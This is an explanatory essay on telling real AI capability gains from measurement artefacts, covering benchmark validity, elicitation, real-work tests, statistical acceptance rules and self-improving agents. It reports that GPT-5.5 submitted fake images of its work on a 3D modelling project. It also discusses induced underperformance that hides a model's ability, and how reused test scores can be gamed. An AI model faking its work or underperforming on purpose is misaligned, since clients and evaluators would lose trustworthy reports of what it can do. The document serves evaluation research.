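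*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reduces the curve of performance against budget to one number, the area under it. Unlike the final score, the area is larger when a method finds good agents early. But two curves that cross can have the same area, so reports should include the plot as well as the number.

A gain that comes only from using more resources is still a gain for the people who use the system. Pu and colleagues point out that the output may really be better even if the explanation for the improvement is wrong. If a developer runs the same search for longer and finds a better program, the search method hasn't improved even though the program has. To show that a new method is better, the developer has to compare it with the old one using the same total resources for proposing, running and checking candidates.

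### Matching the effort spent on elicitation

Developers also put effort into elicitation, for example by trying different prompts until one works well, and this can distort comparisons between models released at different times. Suppose an old model scored 40% with the prompt its developer used at release, but would score 58% with a prompt discovered later. If its successor scores 60% with the later prompt, the published gain is 20 points, but 18 of them come from the better prompt and only 2 from the new model.

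Even trivial features of an answer can have this effect. Kim and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored below an 8-billion one on HotpotQA when the grader required an exact match. The larger model often answered in full sentences, such as "Marcy Playground was formed first", when the grader accepted only the name. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one with a grader that accepted such answers.

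As Harding and Sharadin argue, a fair comparison may need different prompts for different models. Yue and colleagues gave their base and trained models identical prompts without worked examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. The trained maths models had practised with that kind of prompt, so part of their advantage at pass@1 could come from familiarity with it, much like the gains from getting used to a chat template. The researchers left examples out on purpose because examples can also affect how a model reasons.

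Evaluators can give each model the same budget for trying out prompts and scaffolds, tune them on tasks that won't count towards the score, and then test each model with the best setup found for it. They need to repeat this for old models whenever methods improve. They can also usefully report how both models do with a simple prompt. If the new model is 10 points better with a simple prompt and only 2 points better after careful tuning, its main advantage is ease of use, which may matter a great deal to customers but much less to someone estimating what the model could do in expert hands.

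The hardest case is a model that does worse than it could because of how it was trained or instructed. Pu and colleagues note that this induced underperformance can distort measured capability. If the old model underperformed in this way and the new one doesn't, the score will rise even if their abilities are equal. More attempts won't necessarily reveal this, since a model trained or instructed to fail may fail all 256 times. A low pass@k is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can't do something than a high one is that it can. Before attributing a sudden jump in scores to the new model, an evaluator should retest the old one with different instructions and, if possible, a little further training. If a few examples raise its score to the new level, the old model probably had most of the ability already.

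## Do gains on one test appear in other tests and in real work?

A gain may be limited to one test even if the developer has matched the budgets, prompts and tools and found no cheating. If a model has become better at mathematics, it should also do better on mathematics tests its developer didn't target and be more useful to people who need mathematics done.

Psychologists check tests against one another in two ways. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less well with those of tests of different abilities. Convergent validity alone isn't enough. Two maths tests with long, confusing instructions might agree only because both measure how well people follow instructions. They would then agree equally well with a history test that had similar instructions.

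The same checks apply to gains. In this invented example, three developers each train a model on competition mathematics:

| Test | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, the target | +20 points | +20 points | +20 points |
| Maths problems in another style | +1 point | +14 points | +14 points |
| History questions | 0 points | +1 point | +13 points |

Model P has probably learned little beyond the target test. Model Q seems to have improved at mathematics. Model R has improved at something broader, which could be general ability or just a habit of giving answers in the form graders expect.

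Designers of AI benchmarks often don't check whether their tests measure the intended ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper gives the example of the AIME mathematics contest, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers.

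### How well benchmarks agree

Researchers usually measure agreement by ranking the same models on two benchmarks and calculating Spearman's rank correlation. If n models have no tied ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two tests rank models identically and −1 when they rank them in opposite order. If two tests of five models differ only in that first and second place are swapped, and so are fourth and fifth, then four models differ by one rank each and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If instead the third-placed model moves up to first and the top two each drop one place, ρ is 0.7.

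Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that does well on one coding test therefore tends to do well on mathematics tests almost as reliably as on other coding tests. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with so few, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking changes the correlation by 0.1.

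In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the other 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as well as those for the same concept. Summarisation was the exception. But safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all.

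The researchers found a similar pattern in the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-back answers first with one ability estimate per AI model for both benchmarks, then with a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate estimates improved the score by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge. Two reasoning benchmarks were thus at least as different from each other as from a knowledge benchmark.

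Some benchmarks did pass the discriminant test. Refusal benchmarks reward models for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as over-refusal benchmark designers had expected.

How a benchmark is scored also affects which other benchmarks it agrees with. Desai and colleagues examined the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which used multiple choice, exact matching or an AI judge. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. As with coaching in schools, a second test should therefore differ from the first in format.

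BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a better test score can be attributed to the wrong improvement. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer who improved a model's reasoning could therefore report, perhaps wrongly, that it had become less biased.

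### One dimension or several?

If most benchmarks agree, a few underlying quantities may account for most of the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for them with principal component analysis. The first component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it.

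The second component was high for models that did well as agents but badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) questions whether the dominant dimension is a capability at all. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In a standard factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities behind the correlations between tests, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor rose with the number of parameters in a model, so Kearns concludes that it is mostly a proxy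 for size. Kearns proposes a different analysis, in which size influences several abilities and an S-curve converts those abilities into scores. This analysis produced three factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

The S-curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the change to separating size from ability. In the thesis, a version with the S-curve but no information about size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The new analysis predicted scores on unseen tasks better than its main rival on average, but chance could easily have produced the difference (p = 0.64). Even if the first factor does follow size, that may be because larger models have more general ability.

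Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. Only 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested them in two ways:

- The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because the analysis found only one factor large enough to distinguish from random data.
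- The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%.

The structural test detected one dimension, while the predictive test showed that a single number leaves out useful information. Zhu explains that the structural test is much harder to pass. A second factor has to be large to be distinguished from noise in 96 configurations, but even a small improvement in prediction can be detected. Three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks on average, not just the economic ones. The improvement appeared with linear models but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

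The results support using a single index for rough comparisons, but they don't show that a gain on the index will carry over to every task. Evaluators could also use the results to spot suspicious gains, by predicting a new model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others and looking more closely if the real score is far higher. Such a gap wouldn't prove that the developer had prepared for the test, because some models have unusual strengths, as Claude does on agentic tasks.

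### Why do scores rise together?

One explanation for why scores on different tests rise together is that models have a general capability, so improving it helps with almost everything. Another is that newer models beat older ones on most tests for many separate reasons, so scores would rise together even if the tests measured unrelated abilities. Similarly, children aged 5 to 15 with bigger shoes tend to read better because both shoe size and reading skill increase with age. A third explanation is that developers prepare their models for the same kinds of test.

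It is easy to see how much agreement release dates could produce. Suppose a model's scores on two tests are

A = t + a and B = t + b,

where t depends only on its release date, and a and b are unrelated to the date and to each other. If a and b each have variance 1 and t has variance V, the ordinary correlation between the scores is V / (V + 1). With V = 3, it is 0.75, close to the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across all its pairs of benchmarks. If all the models came out in the same month, V would be zero and so would the correlation. Epoch AI warns about this effect. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

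In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Subtracting the effect of date from every benchmark cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but given the uncertainty, the true change could be zero. Zhu points out that the subtraction also removes real progress. Newer models must have something in common that raised their scores, which could be greater ability or more preparation for the tests.

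Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Gains in a contingent world can be real, but a gain in coding and mathematics would be little evidence of a gain in law or medicine unless developers had worked on those too. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent view.

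Comparing models released at about the same time would help separate these explanations. If their rankings still agreed across very different tests, release dates could not be the reason they agreed. Desai and colleagues found the same patterns in models from before and after October 2024, but each group covered many months and a wide range of model sizes.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train copies of one saved model on a single kind of task, then test them on many others. Every copy would have the same release date and starting ability. If training on mathematics also improved legal analysis, that would support a general capability, while gains only on similar tasks would support separate abilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have already found that giving models equal practice largely erased the lead of newer ones on two benchmarks, which supports shared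 preparation as the explanation for those benchmarks.

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general capability dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

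Until someone runs such tests, the variety of benchmarks on which a model has improved matters more than their number. Gains on ten multiple-choice tests may be little better evidence than gains on two, but a gain that also appears in long projects judged by people is much harder to explain by preparation for the tests.

### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index comes close to that kind of evidence. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work after comparing it with the professional's.

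According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that recent gains extend well beyond short questions with fixed answers. It doesn't show how much the models alone improved, because the agents' scaffolds improved too. By July, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 outscored Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, but it had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

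It was important to use human evaluators. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges instead, the judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. The judges had been calibrated on older models, so relying on them would have greatly exaggerated the new models' progress. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model.

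Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on average against the standards that Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can improve a lot on tasks like these before an employer can hand over the work, because someone still has to find and fix the errors in a report that is two-thirds right.

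### Would anyone merge the patch?

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can be graded by a benchmark and reviewed by the people who would have to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of the projects involved reviewed the patches without knowing who or what had written them, and said whether they would accept each one.

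The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

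Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, so the benchmark score rose while the share of acceptable patches barely moved. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, a real gain that the benchmark's tests don't measure.

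METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems. METR estimated that approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that the score overstated how many patches were ready to use, but weak evidence that it overstated the rate of improvement. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, so the gap may be different today.

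Tests can also be too strict, which OpenAI attributes to programmers writing them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI examined problems that its models kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

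### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

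The first and last figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, so the fairer comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not.

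Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Someone still has to review the code, test the product and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code can't replace human work at all. For a simplified illustration, suppose that releases depend equally on code and on human work. Let X and H be the amounts of each compared with before. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

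releases = [ (X^−3 + H^−3) / 2 ]^(−1/3).

If the amount of code rises by 140% and human work stays the same, X is 2.4, H is 1 and releases rise by 23%. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only 26%. If people also got through 30% more reviewing and testing, releases would rise by 56%. The tools are equally good at writing code in every case, and their effect on releases depends on everything else.

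A large, real gain in capability can therefore have only a small effect on output. Low demand can hide a gain too, because a better app still has to attract users. But weak links don't prove that the gain was real. Some of the extra code may be poor, as METR's maintainers found with benchmark patches, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were bad or people hadn't discovered them. They also had little data on software that companies build for their own use.

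Randomised trials avoid some of the problems of comparing people who chose to adopt AI with people who didn't. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials involving 4,867 developers at three companies and found that an early code-completion tool increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In another trial, published in 2025, AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, although the best models at the time could already solve about half the problems on SWE-bench Verified.

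These trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they measured the value of a tool, not the difference between two models. To test whether a new model's higher score matters in practice, a company could randomly assign developers to the old or the new model, keep the rest of their work the same, and record how much code reviewers accept and how much software the company releases. If reviewers accepted much more code but releases hardly changed, the bottleneck would be somewhere after code review. If reviewers accepted no more code than before, the company would have good reason to doubt that the higher score meant much for its own work.

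## How large and how well supported must a gain be before it is accepted?

Before testing a change, developers can write an acceptance rule that sets what result would be enough to adopt it. This helps them avoid replacing a system for a real gain that is too small to justify the switch, or for a large measured gain that is due to luck.

### Setting the standard before the test

An acceptance rule needs a minimum worthwhile gain, the smallest improvement that would justify switching. A company that has to rewrite its prompts and retrain its staff might want at least 3 points, while a developer who can swap two prompts in a minute might accept any gain. The rule also needs a tolerated error rate, which is how often it may accept a change that is no improvement. This rate can be fairly high if the old version is easy to restore, but should be low if later changes will build on the accepted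 one. The rule should also limit how much of the old system's ability the new one may lose.

These choices depend on how much harm mistakes would do, so the people who would be harmed should have a say in them. A developer who wants to announce an improvement has a reason to set the minimum low. A statistician can calculate how many tasks a standard requires, but not how much it matters to a hospital when a new system fails a task the old one could do.

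Official guidance mostly concerns testing procedure. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, and asked for comments on it (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network tells evaluators to settle the purpose of a test first and recommends power analysis, which estimates how likely a test of a given size is to detect a gain of a given size. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so others must decide how large a gain is enough.

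The share of accepted changes that are mistakes can be much higher than the tolerated error rate. If 10 of every 100 proposed changes are real improvements, a test that detects 80% of them and wrongly accepts 5% of the others will accept, on average, 8 real improvements and 4.5 useless changes, so 36% of the accepted changes are mistakes. Lowering the error rate to 1% without adding tasks reduces that share to about 14%, but the test then detects only about 56% of the real improvements.

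### Is 76 out of 100 better than 70?

In the earlier example, the old model solved 70 of 100 tasks and the new one 76, with 14 tasks gained and 8 lost. That comparison ignored luck. An exact paired test takes luck into account by looking only at the 22 tasks whose result changed, because the other 78 don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 14 heads in 22 tosses is

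[C(22, 14) + C(22, 15) + … + C(22, 22)] / 2^22 ≈ 0.143.

The two-sided p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction, is twice that, about 0.29. Equally good models with 22 changed tasks would produce such a split more than a quarter of the time, so luck could easily explain the gain. To get p below the customary 0.05, the new model would have had to gain at least 17 of the 22 tasks.

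The high p-value doesn't show that the models are equal. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from −3 to +15 points, so the new model could be slightly worse or much better. More tasks with the same proportions would be more convincing:

| Tasks | Gained | Lost | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 8 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 28 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 42 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 70 | 40 | 0.006 |

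An evaluator planning a new test should also allow for bad luck. Even if the true rates of gains and losses are exactly 14% and 8%, a 300-task test will fail to reach the 0.05 cutoff about two times in five. An 80% chance of detecting the gain requires about 500 tasks. If the minimum worthwhile gain is 3 points and the measured gain is 6 points, the test needs more than 900 tasks for the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum.

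Chance affects such a comparison in two ways. The models might answer differently on another run, and the 100 tasks are only a sample of the work people care about. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the February 2026 guide AI 800-3, therefore distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Running each task many times makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but it can't remove the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks.

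*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like item response theory. With results from 22 models on three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did. But it requires more assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them.

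### How reuse wears out a held-out test

Developers who make many changes usually test them all on the same tasks, held out of training. The first score is a fair estimate. But if they keep the changes that score well and build on them, the system gradually adapts to accidental features of those tasks, even if nobody reads them.

In an extreme case, a competitor can raise a test score using nothing but the scores of earlier submissions. Suppose the competitor repeatedly submits random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees each score. The competitor keeps every submission that scored above 50%, reverses all the answers in the others, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This final submission will score about 60% after 100 random submissions and about 79% after 1,000. On new questions, the competitor would still be right only half the time.

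Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that the usual statistical calculation works only for submissions fixed before anyone sees a score. Mittal and Gupta's bound for a finite audit also relies on this calculation. When people choose submissions in response to earlier scores, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions.

### The Ladder

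Blum and Hardt's solution, for machine-learning competitions, is to report a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. They state the algorithm in terms of loss, such as the share of wrong answers:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η.
2. The organiser measures each new submission's loss on the held-out data.
3. If the loss is below the best reported loss by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best. The first submission always counts as a new best.
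4. Otherwise, the organiser reports the old best again and does not reveal the new loss.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 2 points, given as accuracy:

| Submission | Measured accuracy (hidden) | Accuracy needed for a new best | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | – | 70% |
| 2 | 71.4% | Above 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.6% | Above 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 73.8% | Above 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 74.3% | Above 74% | 74% |

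This makes the attack with random answers nearly useless. If the margin is 5 points and the reported best is 50%, a random submission to the 1,000-question test has less than a one in a thousand chance of changing the reported best. The competitor can't tell which of the submissions that left it unchanged were slightly better than chance.

The guarantee holds whatever strategy the competitor uses. After t submissions to a test of n questions, the chance that the reported best is wrong by more than ε + η, for any positive ε, is at most

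exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1 ).

The proof works by counting the different sequences of reported losses a competitor could see. The reported loss can fall only about 1/η times and stays the same between falls, so the number of possible sequences is limited. The ordinary calculation can therefore cover every submission that might occur in any of them.

With ε and η both at 0.05, an organiser needs about 50,000 held-out examples to be 95% sure that the reported best score is within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, though a million submissions would require only about 81,000. The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the population of interest, and that competitors learn about the hidden answers only from the reported scores. A competitor with several accounts gets several sets of scores, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*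 (2015) finds that the data required grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues described in 2015, is based on a similar idea, and Blum and Hardt name related work by the same group as an inspiration. When a developer asks how well something works, the method compares the results on the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they aren't, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. Dwork and colleagues wanted accurate answers to every question a developer might ask, which is a harder problem than the Ladder's. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can solve it for many more than n² questions when each may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder is not subject to this limit because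 it only has to be accurate about the best submission so far.

The margin can also hide real progress. If a developer makes three improvements of 1 point each, a Ladder with a 2-point margin won't report a higher score until the third. A developer who discards every change that doesn't raise the reported score will throw away all three.

Repeated use doesn't always make a held-out test unreliable quickly. On submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as the ordinary method, because little overfitting had occurred. ImageNet's rankings also held up after years of competition on the same photographs. The risk of overfitting is probably greater when an automated system submits thousands of versions and responds to every score. NIST has a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*,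 but even a test with secret questions can become unreliable if developers may resubmit freely and see each exact score.

### Rules for agents that keep changing themselves

Some agents now repeatedly propose and adopt changes to themselves without human review. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof for each change, while two newer rules require statistical evidence. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each proposed change as a series of bets. The SGM method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a single error budget for the whole sequence of changes.

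| Rule | When it accepts a change | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | The machine proves that the change is more useful than carrying on without it | Accepted changes are useful by the machine's own standard | The machine's axioms are true |
| PACE | Bets on paired results reach a set amount | A useless change has at most a 5% chance of acceptance | A useless change is no more likely to gain a task than to lose one |
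| SGM | Fresh paired results pass a test that gets stricter with each attempt | At most a 5% chance of accepting any useless change in the whole run | Each test is valid given everything that came before, and the agent can't alter the evaluator |

A Gödel machine accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is better than continuing as before, which includes continuing to search for an even better change. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out that its axioms can include probabilities, so an uncertain world doesn't rule out proofs. But developers don't have suitable models and proofs for complex learning systems. A machine that waited for them would have to reject nearly every change that developers now make, including the good ones.

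PACE is easy to try on the 14-to-8 example. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of it on each changed task, so a gain multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. After 14 gains and 8 losses, the wealth is

1.5^14 × 0.5^8 ≈ 1.14,

which is nowhere near enough. (The order matters, since eight gains in a row at the start would have been sufficient.) If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth never rises above 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks.

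With bets of this size, the wealth tends to grow only if the new version gains more than about 63% of the changed tasks. If the new version is a real improvement but gains only 60% of them, the wealth will usually shrink in the long run. Smaller bets would work better for modest improvements but would take longer to confirm large ones.

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. The agents were small Qwen models that revised their own prompts and tested the revisions on the same 40 questions each time. When no large improvement was available, the common rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement on a separate test. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse. PACE accepted less than one change per run on average. When one large improvement was available, PACE accepted it and nothing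 else. When the available improvement was only 18 points, PACE kept 14 of them on average, while the common rule kept all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes. These experiments used only three to five runs per setting. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE when the improvement was obvious.

PACE limits the error for each candidate, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes might accept five. Its proof also leaves out the effect of using the same questions to think up the next change. SGM covers the whole run by giving each attempt a smaller share of the budget. In one version, attempt number k may have an error rate of at most

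0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Failed attempts use up their share too. For a change with the same proportions of gains and losses as in the 14-to-8 example, the required number of tasks would rise like this:

| Attempt | Allowed error rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | About 270 |
| 10 | 0.045% | About 700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | About 1,200 |

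In one demonstration, SGM evaluated changes to the training of an image classifier. The first change beat its predecessor on a preliminary test and again on 25,000 fresh random draws from a separate set of images. On those draws, only the new version was right 3,941 times and only the old version was right 954 times, so SGM accepted the change. The next change gained 0.43 points on the preliminary test, but on the new draws only the new version was right 401 times and only the old version was right 405 times, so SGM rejected it.

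Wu, Yin and colleagues compared SGM with less strict rules in a simulated task of tuning a numerical method. Accepting changes after a brief screening led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. SGM accepted no such changes and ended with slightly better performance, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change also accepted none, and it needed fewer evaluations than SGM.

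In four other simulations, SGM accepted a useless change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for the ordinary test, but it produced worse systems in all four. It rejected more good changes, and almost all the changes it was right to reject where the ordinary test did not would have had no effect. One small improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at an error rate of 5%, but less than a 5% chance at the error rate allowed for the tenth attempt. Wu, Yin and colleagues also prove that an agent with a fixed lifetime budget will eventually stop accepting changes if each attempt can supply only a limited amount of evidence.

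These results favour the simpler test when a useless change does little harm and people can reverse it. A lifetime budget makes more sense when a single bad change could cause serious damage, although SGM limits only the chance of a mistake, not the damage it does.

### Limits on losses

Checking a regression limit, such as the earlier rule that an update may lose at most 5% of what the old model solved, also requires enough data. If a developer tests only 70 tasks that the old model could solve, the new model must solve all of them for the developer to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a tool that can return "inconclusive" when there are too few paired results, which is safer than treating every failure to find a loss as evidence that there was none.

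Random variation between runs can also look like a regression. If a model solves each of its tasks 90% of the time, a second run of the same model will fail about 10% of the tasks it solved in the first. Pu and colleagues describe a benchmark that rescores the unchanged agent alongside each update to account for this.

Developers can use software tests as a regression limit for changes to an agent's code. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents TeSearch, which has a language model write tests for this purpose. TeSearch makes many small, deliberate changes to the code, looks for tests that fail as a result, and tries to keep the number of tests low.

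To evaluate TeSearch, the researchers had GPT-5.4 revise eight parts of a coding agent's scaffold. Some of its instructions were to make the code faster or tidier without changing what it did, and others described similar edits that would change its behaviour. After two people had checked the revisions, 217 that changed behaviour and 253 that didn't remained:

| Tests used | Behaviour-changing revisions rejected | Harmless revisions rejected |
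|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests | 55 of 217 (25.3%) | 0 of 253 |
| TeSearch | 130 of 217 (59.9%) | 10 of 253 (4.0%) |

The difference between TeSearch and the project's own tests was largest in code that interprets the model's answers or prepares its input. In the code that extracts actions from the model's text, TeSearch caught 14 of 25 behaviour-changing revisions, while the project's tests caught 1. Project tests mostly check that the code does its job, whereas TeSearch also checks details such as separators and default settings.

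TeSearch still missed 87 of the 217 revisions. It also cannot distinguish good changes in behaviour from bad ones, because it treats the old behaviour as correct. That suits a revision meant only to save time, but it could block one that fixes a mistake in the old code. A rule for accepting real improvements therefore needs evidence about performance as well as a check for unexpected changes.

Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each update may lose 5% of what the previous version could do, ten updates could leave about 60% of the original abilities, even though every update met the limit. Wu, Yin and colleagues cite earlier research on this gradual decline, known as "bio-creep", in medical prediction software. Developers can guard against it by comparing each new version with both its predecessor and a fixed early version.

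## Can a system that improves itself tell real gains from apparent ones?

An acceptance rule can protect against lucky scores, but it is useful only if the scores measure the right thing. This is harder to establish when an AI system proposes changes to itself and also helps to judge them. The problem is older than language models. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Developers now want systems to do more of this judging themselves.

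### How errors pass to later versions

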